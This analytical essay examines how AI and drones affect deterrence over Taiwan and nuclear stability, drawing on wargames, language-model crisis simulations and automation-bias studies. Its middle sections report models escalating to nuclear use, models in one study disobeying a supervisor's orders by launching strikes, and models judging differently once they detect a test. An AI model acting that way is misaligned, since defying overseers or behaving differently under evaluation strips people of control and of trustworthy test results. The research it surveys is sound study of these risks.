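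Taiwan would need larger weapons to hit ships further from shore. A Hornet has the range to cross the strait, but it was not designed to sink ships. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, has done better at sea with anti-ship missiles and explosive drone boats, which sank several Russian warships and drove much of the Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. Those ships were not part of a huge landing fleet with heavy air cover, so the comparison overstates Taiwan's chances. But an invasion fleet would have to come to a few known beaches, which would make its ships easier to find.

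Suppose, as a rough calculation, that stopping an invasion means disabling 100 ships, with three hits each. If the fleet stops 93% of incoming weapons, about the share that a well-defended Russian site stops on a good day, Taiwan has to launch nearly 4,300 weapons. At 97%, it has to launch 10,000. Ukraine used about that many Hornets in three months, but a landing might be over in days. A navy with moving ships, decoys and fighter cover might stop an even larger share. Taiwan could reduce the number by starting with anti-ship missiles that need only one hit.

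These weapons would have to be on the island beforehand. Ukraine receives parts and ammunition by road and rail from friendly neighbours, but China could blockade Taiwan. American reinforcements would come from Okinawa, more than 600 kilometres away, or from Guam, well over 2,000 kilometres away. A short war would also leave little time to adapt or to produce more weapons. Kaushal argues that Russia would have the same difficulty in a war with NATO, and that it has reason to buy more expensive weapons with a better chance of reaching their targets because the opening period would matter so much.

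China can use cheap drones too, and it has a larger drone industry than Taiwan or the United States. It could send thousands of them to exhaust Taiwan's air defences before firing its better missiles. Taiwan could lose its radars and ports and still sink enough landing ships to defeat the invasion, provided its launchers were mobile and well hidden. The sea probably gives Taiwan a bigger advantage than any software. AI would help most by letting scattered missile and drone crews find ships after losing contact with headquarters.

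### What each theory of deterrence can take from the wars

Schmidt and Work are right that cheap, precise weapons can make an invasion much harder, and the wars support their calls for factories, spare stocks and constant updates. The evidence for their belief in superiority is weaker. Ukraine has stopped a larger army without a lasting lead in AI, and American superiority did not stop Iran from threatening shipping and using up costly interceptors. Taiwan could have a strong defence even if the United States and China were equal in AI.

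The prospect of a long war of attrition can itself deter an attack. In the earlier calculation, fighting cost the attacker 10, and an attacker with a 0.6 chance of victory expected to gain 18. If drones turn a quick campaign into years of losses and the cost rises to 40, the same attacker expects to lose 12. But this deters the attacker only if it expects a long war. The Latvian service reports that in 2022 Putin's government expected Ukraine to surrender and the West not to pay for Ukraine's defence. A Chinese government that expected Taiwan to collapse in a week would base its decision on the lower cost, however many drones Taiwan had.

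The critics find the war in Ukraine reassuring because it suggests that a lead in military AI would not bring sudden victory. An attacker that expects a long war gains less from striking before its rival's new programme is ready, and a government that has fallen behind has some reason to wait because it can copy and counter its rival's weapons. The short life of each innovation is more worrying, because a government with a secret weapon that might work 70% of the time this year and 8% three years from now has a reason to use it early. That is a weak motive for starting a war over Taiwan, which would do far more harm than letting a weapon go to waste, but in a crisis it would add to the pressure to strike first.

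## Whether machine speed causes escalation

Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two drone swarms starting a battle over a glint of sunlight is hypothetical. The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide little evidence of how likely such a battle is, because governments deliberately started both. Researchers have instead used wargames, in which people or AI models play out an invented crisis, and experiments on how people handle a machine's advice. Few of these vary the speed of the machines, so most of the evidence is indirect.

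### People commanding automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reported on a wargame about a conventional conflict. Players commanded autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to give them, partly to show resolve. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

A commander who sets weapons to return fire immediately has made a threat that will be carried out even if the commander later hesitates. If the rival cannot tell that the weapons are set this way, the commander has given up the chance to ask whether the first shot was a mistake and gained no deterrence. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

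RAND called the work exploratory and drew these lessons from a single wargame. One game can show that fast weapons may escalate a conflict, but not how often they would, or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared how national security professionals responded in simulated crises when a rival shot down a drone and when it shot down a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. Participants retaliated less for the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, explains that the side that sent the drone is "losing a machine but not a man or woman on board". This finding fits President Trump's decision in June 2019 not to strike Iran over a lost drone.

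It is the best evidence that unmanned weapons can calm a crisis, but it concerns the effect of losing a drone rather than the effect of machine speed. People decided how to respond, and they had time to think. The result might also have been different if the drone had killed someone before the rival shot it down.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to escalate. The net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose crewed patrols produce 10 clashes a year, each with a 5% chance of becoming a serious crisis. That averages 0.5 serious crises a year. If drones raise the number of clashes to 40 and cut the chance to 1%, the average falls to 0.4, but if they cut it only to 2%, the average rises to 0.8. The real figures for the Taiwan Strait are unknown.

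A third set of games tested whether a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. In early 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises, described in its *Algorithmic Stability*, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. Players led Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State. Both states had nuclear weapons. Unknown to the players, the organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated in each of three rounds. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other did not.

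In the opening crisis, players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not chose similar strategies, mixing diplomacy and economic pressure with military moves. Their estimates of the nuclear risk were also similar throughout. In the last round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who knew about its AI responded with limited strikes, while the others responded with heavier but still non-nuclear ones. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

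A sample of 29 players is too small to support that conclusion. If 6 of 15 people in one group and 10 of 14 in the other had chosen force, a standard statistical test would not have found the difference significant, though a gap between 40% and 71% would matter a great deal in a real crisis. The games also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and did not involve software firing weapons. The result on uncertainty is more useful, because it supports the worry that a hidden capability may provoke a rival instead of deterring it.

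### Language models as leaders

Since 2024 researchers have also let large language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models. Eight invented countries, each run by a model, chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and another model worked out the consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful moves were more common. No people played the same game, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

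*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of models in the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China with two moves and 21 possible actions. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated players hardly interacted, whereas a real discussion might have brought out objections.

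The study that drew the most attention, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

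At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concession options. The most accommodating move they made, a return to the starting position, came up 45 times.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose that outcome in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the game's "accident" rule raised it to all-out war. This rule had a small chance of replacing any move with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. If they were equally likely at every choice in an average game of about 31 choices, roughly one choice in 16 resulted in an accident, which is presumably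 far more often than real nuclear orders go wrong.

### Deadlines, goals and menus

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two conditions.

| GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Typical peak of escalation (450 = first tactical nuclear use, 1,000 = all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
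| Games it won | 0% | 75% |

The deadline was a final turn, not a limit on thinking time, so this result is not proof that time pressure causes escalation. GPT-5.2 could reason for as long on turn 15 as on turn 1. But a side losing near the end had no later turns in which to recover, and perhaps none in which to face the consequences of its actions. Suppose certain defeat is worth −100, victory is worth +100, and a last-minute nuclear strike has a 30% chance of bringing victory. If a failed strike is simply another defeat, striking is worth −40, which is better than certain defeat. In a real war, however, the other side would still be able to retaliate after the deadline. If a failed strike brings nuclear retaliation worth −1,000, striking is worth −670, which is much worse than certain defeat.

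Games about a feared first strike or the survival of a regime had deadlines, while games about alliances did not, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes. Claude's typical peak was about 850 with and without a deadline. The overall result resembles a closing window for preventive war more than war at machine speed. It also suggests that testing a model only in calm, open-ended conversations is not enough to conclude that it is restrained.

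The prompts also shaped the rest of the play. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The briefing for one of the two leaders described that leader as unpredictable. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy, but Claude used similar language when it played the same leader. The briefing does not fully explain this behavior, because Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none.

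Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to reproduce Payne's results but did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They found ways to avoid war, even after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the simulated crisis escalated to nuclear use. The analysts ran each version only a few times.

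League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of the goals they are given in a game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts the models were trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy contain much more about making threats than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Both explanations could be true, since a goal might bring out a habit the model learned from the texts. League and Dawson propose a test that would take few resources, with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

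More detailed scenarios seem to produce less dramatic results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulated crises run by AI models in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military targets. Stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than decisive victories. These results are reassuring only compared with Payne's games, since even limited nuclear use would be a catastrophe.

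Panda and Reddie object to treating any game between models as a forecast of war, because wargames exist to study how people think under pressure. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will increasingly decide together, so AI's part in those decisions needs study too. Their Napoleonic games also give good reason for caution. France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was reproducing history instead of responding to the game. Running such a model more times would not correct the error.

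### Language models as advisers

Governments are much more likely to ask a model for options than to put it in charge. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

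In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Both this study and Payne's included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap between 2% and 95%.

The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, while Payne counted games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, about 47% of games with 31 choices would include nuclear use. Even a rate that looks negligible for one recommendation would therefore be alarming if commanders consulted the system every few hours during a long crisis.

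The models' roles explain some of the remaining difference. A model playing a leader has a record of earlier threats, faces an opponent that retaliates, and makes moves that take effect without anyone's approval. A model acting as an adviser in this benchmark answers one question about a situation it did not create, and a person can reject its advice. An adviser is therefore less dangerous, but it can still do harm by influencing which options leaders consider. If its lists of options repeatedly include a nuclear threat, leaders may come to see that threat as an ordinary step.

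The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options on each run, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A leader who asked only once would not know that a second try might produce a different answer. However, Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on these questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

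The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when North Korea was the state seeking advice, and in 10% when it was the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, but by no more than 8 percentage points.

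The list of options also affected the models' answers. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, mostly to propose combinations of the listed options or attach conditions to them. Across all subjects, proposals that departed from the model's usual answer moved towards restraint or cooperation eight times and towards force four times. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that fixed options make models look somewhat more aggressive than they would be if they answered freely, but the numbers are very small.

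The benchmark's main weakness is that no experts answered the same questions, so it does not show whether people would also disagree with one another and threaten nuclear use in 15% of cases. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes another problem in its title. If a model can tell a test from real use, its test results are a poor guide to the advice it would give in a military headquarters.

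### People who trust the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, makes people less likely to notice bad advice before it does harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, sometimes a wrong one, and the cadet could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

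On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. But they rejected correct advice from the AI in 44% of trials, about as often as the public did.

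This result is encouraging about training, but the survey differed from a real crisis. The cadets were not yet serving officers, no lives were at risk, and the survey took about 12 minutes. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found in the full survey of 9,000 people that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. Armed forces that hand out new tools quickly will create many users with a little knowledge.

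Accuracy can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may still be worth having, because fewer bad decisions can get through even when operators catch a smaller share of the errors. If a system errs in 10% of cases and its operators catch 80% of the errors, 20 bad decisions in every 1,000 get through. If it errs in 1% of cases and they catch only 20%, 8 get through.

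American Patriot batteries made such mistakes in Iraq in 2003, when they fired on friendly aircraft. One shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 found that a Patriot radar had locked on to the aircraft and fired at the radar first. Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had in effect made a pre-emptive attack on friendly forces.

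The Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Even a very low error rate would not have prevented such accidents. Coalition aircraft flew about 40,000 sorties in the campaign, so a system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have made about four such errors.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Requiring a human in the loop would not have saved the passengers, because the crew made the mistake.

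None of these incidents started a war. The Patriots hit allies, who had no reason to retaliate. Iran was already fighting Iraq when it lost the airliner, and within about two weeks it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution. The incidents are strong evidence that trained crews misidentify aircraft when they have seconds to decide, but only weak evidence about what a rival government would do next.

### Whether AI could buy time

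The Vincennes case also supports the more hopeful view that AI prevents the first mistake through better identification. Horowitz applies the same idea to warning, giving the example of a leader who gains four minutes because software confirms a missile launch sooner. CSIS adds that algorithms reduce uncertainty and that a program trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because war is rare.

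That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a program's caution depends at least as much on how sensitive its designers make it as on the history it learned from. If an attack is coming in 2% of crises, a program that never predicts one is right 98% of the time but useless for warning. Its designers would have to make it more sensitive, which would produce more false alarms.

There is good evidence that AI saves staff time. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. American forces used much of the time saved to attack thousands of targets in a short period. The software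 didn't require this, and a government could use the time to check a report or telephone a rival, but commanders in the middle of a war had good reasons to carry out more strikes.

Players in the CSIS games tried to slow things down. They wanted direct contact with the leaders of Purple, their rival, and some proposed interfering with its decision-making software to give people a chance to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. Attacking a rival's computers to gain time could therefore backfire. The players' behavior is some evidence against the view that leaders would simply follow an AI system's advice, though the players had no such system advising them.

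No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether AI gives leaders more time and whether they use it well. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by giving experienced officials the same ambiguous attack warning, randomly assigning them five minutes or an hour to respond, and giving half of each group an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Comparing how many officials in each group checked a second source before recommending a strike would provide better evidence about the effects of machine speed than another tournament between language models.

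### What carries over to a crisis over Taiwan

If China shot down an American drone near Taiwan, Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the United States would probably respond less forcefully than if a pilot had died. There is less reason to expect similar restraint from China if one of its drones were attacked there, because it might see the attack as a challenge to its claim to the island.

Automatic return fire is riskier. RAND's game shows how it could widen a conflict before leaders understood what was happening, and the Patriot incidents show that automated systems can misidentify aircraft even when trained crews operate them. Neither provides a rate from which to estimate the likelihood of war. Both strengthen the case for keeping automatic missile defence separate from strikes on launch sites, because a single sensor error could otherwise trigger an attack on the Chinese mainland.

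The language models in these studies were already behind the best available by December 2026, and a military system would add its own instructions, documents and tools. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of what the Pentagon's or the PLA's software would recommend. The same model can look restrained or reckless depending on its goal, deadline and options, and this is the finding most likely to hold for newer models. A headquarters that wants to rely on a model would have to test the exact version it uses, under the conditions it expects, and repeat the tests after every update. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time for this testing.

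## Whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence

A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, however good its AI is. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Rodriguez that AI will have limited power to make one country dominant as long as that country's rivals keep a secure second-strike capability. In his 2026 interview with Gardels, Schmidt warned that this foundation of deterrence "disintegrates" as AI gets better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers.

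AI could also mislead the people who judge whether a nuclear attack has begun. A government that feared a rival's AI programme might attack that programme, which would mean hacking or bombing targets inside a nuclear-armed country.

### From a satellite image to a destroyed launcher

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy. More accurate guidance had removed much of the protection that concrete silos once gave. By their calculation, an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance by 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. They expected better sensors to make weapons that survive by hiding, such as missiles carried on trucks, easier to destroy as well.

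An attacker has to complete several steps to destroy one of those trucks, and the defender can interfere with each.

| Step | How AI could help the attacker | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible launcher | Search satellite and radar images of a whole country | Use tunnels and forests, and move when no satellite is overhead |
| Tell it from a lorry or a decoy | Combine images with radio signals and traffic patterns | Build decoys, disguise launchers and transmit false signals |
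| Follow it until a warhead arrives | Predict its route and pass it from one sensor to the next | Move at random, and jam or shoot down the sensors |
| Destroy it | Correct the aim at the last moment | Drive off on warning, or shelter under rock |

Following the truck is especially hard. Half an hour after a satellite last saw it, roughly the flight time of a missile from the United States to China, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If a warhead wrecks vehicles within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover that circle. With a missile that arrives in ten minutes it needs about a dozen, and with a drone overhead and a missile that accepts new coordinates in flight, it might need only one. (Trucks keep mostly to roads, so the real numbers would be lower.)

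The chances multiply across the four steps. If each step works 98% of the time, the attacker destroys about 92% of the launchers. To destroy 99%, it needs each step to work about 99.75% of the time.

### The last few launchers

If an attacker has a 0.9 chance of destroying each of a country's 100 mobile launchers, 10 survive on average. Assuming for now that the fate of each launcher is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 0.99, one survives on average and the chance that none does is 37%. Even such an extraordinarily effective attack has a 63% chance of leaving at least one missile that could destroy a city.

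Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same program would search for all 100 launchers and a flaw in it would affect many of those searches at once.

| Attacker's performance | Launchers that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for each launcher, independent | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 for each launcher, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99% chance of destroying all 100, 1% chance of destroying none | 1 | 99% |
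| As in the second row, but with a 20% chance that a new camouflage net saves half the launchers | About 11 | 29% |

Shared errors can therefore help the attacker as well as hurt it. A government that believed the third row might be tempted to strike. But it would struggle to tell a 1% chance of a hidden flaw from a 20% chance, because it cannot rehearse the attack against the real target. James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can correct it because it runs every day, while a disarming strike happens only once. Simulations help only as far as their assumptions hold, and nobody can check the important assumptions beforehand.

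Decoys make the attacker's task harder. Suppose the defender adds 400 dummy launchers and the attacker has 300 warheads. If the attacker cannot tell real launchers from fake ones, it hits 60% of each at random, and about 41 real launchers survive. Software that recognises 99% of the real launchers and mistakes only a fifth of the dummies for real ones would cut the number of survivors to two. This is a large gain for the attacker, and the best reason to take Lieber and Press seriously. The defender might respond by making real launchers look like ordinary lorries. If the software then misses 10% of the real launchers, about 11 survive, however well it identifies the dummies.

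Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI will make hidden nuclear forces easier to find. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that merging data from many kinds of sensor is harder than optimists assume, and that AI will also help people who want to deceive those sensors. Fearon agrees, and adds that no computer can predict some things. If a commander picks tonight's hiding place by tossing a coin in a closed room, no amount of intelligence can reveal the location in advance.

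### Submarines and slow repairs

A missile submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour to stay quiet could be anywhere in almost 150,000 square kilometres of sea a day after a sensor last heard it. AI might pick its sound out of the ocean's noise, and the Chinese army is trying to buy software for that. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, but Moscow responded by building quieter boats and patrolling waters its own fleet could guard.

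An attacker would have to destroy the submarines and the truck-mounted launchers at nearly the same time. If four submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, it has an 81% chance of sinking all four. With a 37% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, its chance of complete success falls to 30%.

The pace of research is a better reason for worry than any present system. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out how slowly the defender can rebuild. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and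 the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI made these submarines trackable in 2035, the navy could not replace them quickly.

Most of the countermeasures Fearon describes are quicker than that. A country can build decoys, change its patrol routes or cut its command computers off from outside networks within months or a few years. He also mentions a much grimmer option, in which a state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities and leave them there. That might restore deterrence, but it would make an accident or a rogue officer far more dangerous. Fearon argues convincingly that a disarming strike would remain extremely risky, but he concedes that the arms racing to keep it that way could bring dangers of its own.

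### Fear of a strike that nobody can yet make

Russia is already arming against American capabilities that do not yet exist. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite wear on some of its forces and growing American missile defences. Russia has still developed the Burevestnik, partly as a hedge against better defences in future. The missile's reactor would let it fly long, roundabout routes past radars and interceptors. If only ten missiles with one warhead each survived a first strike, a shield that stopped 80% of them would let two through.

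A weapon that preserves a country's ability to retaliate can make a first strike against it less attractive, so Russia's Burevestnik missile is arguably stabilising. But in a crisis Russia might launch it early to keep it safe, just as it might send missile trucks and submarines out of their bases. Such a move could signal resolve and discourage an attack, or it could look like preparation for a Russian one. American software that spotted the move sooner would give officials more time to work out which it was, but it would also increase the number of alarming moves they saw.

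China has a smaller nuclear force than Russia and noisier submarines than the United States, so it has more reason to worry. It could respond by building more launchers. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, having 300 instead of 100 would cut the chance that none survives from 37% to about 5%. That would make crises safer but intensify the arms race, particularly if Washington added warheads to match. Chinese leaders would have to start building years before they knew whether the American threat was real. Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that such fear can be enough to cause preventive action, even if the feared capability is a fantasy.

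Launching on warning, or firing before the incoming warheads land, is much cheaper. It removes the need for launchers to survive an attack but makes the government depend entirely on its warning system being right.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a command centre outside Moscow, had instructions to pass the alert to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

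Petrov used knowledge about American strategy that was not built into the satellite system. Schmidt told Gardels that an AI built for speed might not have made the same judgment. Schmidt worries less about a malfunction than about a machine that works "exactly as designed, with bad data". A programmer could easily have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but it is hard to think of every such rule in advance.

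Passing on the alert could have led to a Soviet launch, but Schmidt overstates the risk when he calls a launch almost certain. Petrov controlled no missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the report, and Soviet ground radars would have found nothing a few minutes later. Soviet leaders were unusually nervous that autumn, so the danger was real, but nobody can say how large it was. The case became famous because one man overruled a machine and was right. We cannot infer from it how often people wrongly overrule machines, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did five years later.

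American officers had also caught a false alarm in November 1979, when a test scenario on their warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack. They checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles. This precedent is more reassuring because catching the error depended on independent sensors and a routine for consulting them rather than on who happened to be on duty.

Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles might also fail today. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said that the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear weapons (quoted in Perry World House, 2026). A Russian or Chinese officer who had read that could not assume that an alarm showing only five missiles was false.

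AI could make early warning more accurate by recognising reflections and other familiar causes of false alarms. But Horowitz points out that designers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. Hackers might also feed it false signals. Rare errors would still matter because the system would run constantly. If it assessed 1,000 suspicious heat sources a year and misread one in 10,000 as an attack, it would raise a false alarm about once a decade. If the armed forces had cut the number of watch officers, or the officers had learned to trust the system, perhaps no one would question the alarm.

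Software can mislead leaders well before any alarm sounds. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to a declassified 1990 US intelligence review, the program scored Soviet power as a share of American power, and the score was falling by 1984. A score that seems to confirm what leaders already fear is harder to dispute than five missiles on a screen, which an officer like Petrov can reject.

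### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which Russia inherited. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts Horowitz describes, the system checks for signs of a nuclear attack and then tries to contact the General Staff. If nobody answers, it passes the authority to launch to local commanders and fires rockets that broadcast the order. In this version, people still carry out the launch, but their superiors are presumably dead by then.

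Perimeter may have made the Cold War safer in one respect. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire at the first alarm. *Out of the Loop Again* reports a similar argument for automation today, which is that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave less time to respond and might destroy a country's command system before it could give an order.

The safeguard in such a system is that several things have to go wrong at once. If a false detection and a loss of contact with headquarters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during a crisis, and the two are independent, both will happen together in one in a million crises. However, a cyberattack or a large power failure could cause both, which might bring the chance closer to 1 in 1,000. An attacker hunting launchers faces the same problem of shared errors.

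Horowitz's main conclusion is that governments will probably take more risks with AI in nuclear command if they doubt their second-strike forces than if they trust them. He admits that there is little evidence so far, since states have only begun to adopt the technology. If he is right, American progress in finding Russian or Chinese launchers could lead Moscow or Beijing to automate more of the decision to launch, which would make Americans less safe too.

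### AI in American nuclear command

In the United States, a person has to start a nuclear launch, after which a largely automatic system has long carried the order to crews in the field. AI seems to have changed little of this so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that for the Pentagon, putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention one current use, in the cybersecurity of the nuclear command network. This is among the safer uses, although a program that can block suspicious traffic might one day block a genuine order.

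Governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that people should keep control of these weapons. Schmidt also wants people to make the launch decision. But a president who authorises every launch still depends on advisers' reports, and Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for the intelligence and planning behind those reports. A language model could process an analyst's summary of Chinese missile movements even if the nuclear command system contained no language models.

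### Conventional weapons that reach nuclear forces

A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional weapons, but some of the targets would also have nuclear roles. China's DF-26 missile can reach Guam with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and American commanders would want to destroy its launchers to protect ships and bases. Suppose China has 100 launchers, 20 of them carrying nuclear missiles. If AI-assisted targeting helps American forces destroy 60 launchers, they will on average destroy 12 of the nuclear ones, even though nobody in Washington decided to attack China's deterrent. Beijing would see its nuclear force shrinking and might not believe that this was unintended.

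The United States has a similar weakness in space. The satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles heading for an aircraft carrier, which gives the Chinese army a reason to blind them early. A program that ranked targets by their value to the American battle network might put these satellites near the top, unless someone had programmed it to account for their role in nuclear warning. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the events that could lead to nuclear use. Blinding the satellites for conventional reasons would therefore be inadvertent escalation, like the march north in Korea.

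AI could reduce this risk by marking such targets as off limits or by warning a commander that the next strike would hit a nuclear unit. Both uses require knowing which units are nuclear, and China gains some protection from leaving Washington unsure. Governments could also separate their nuclear and conventional networks, at considerable cost. Meanwhile, faster conventional strikes give either side less time to notice what it has hit.

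### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

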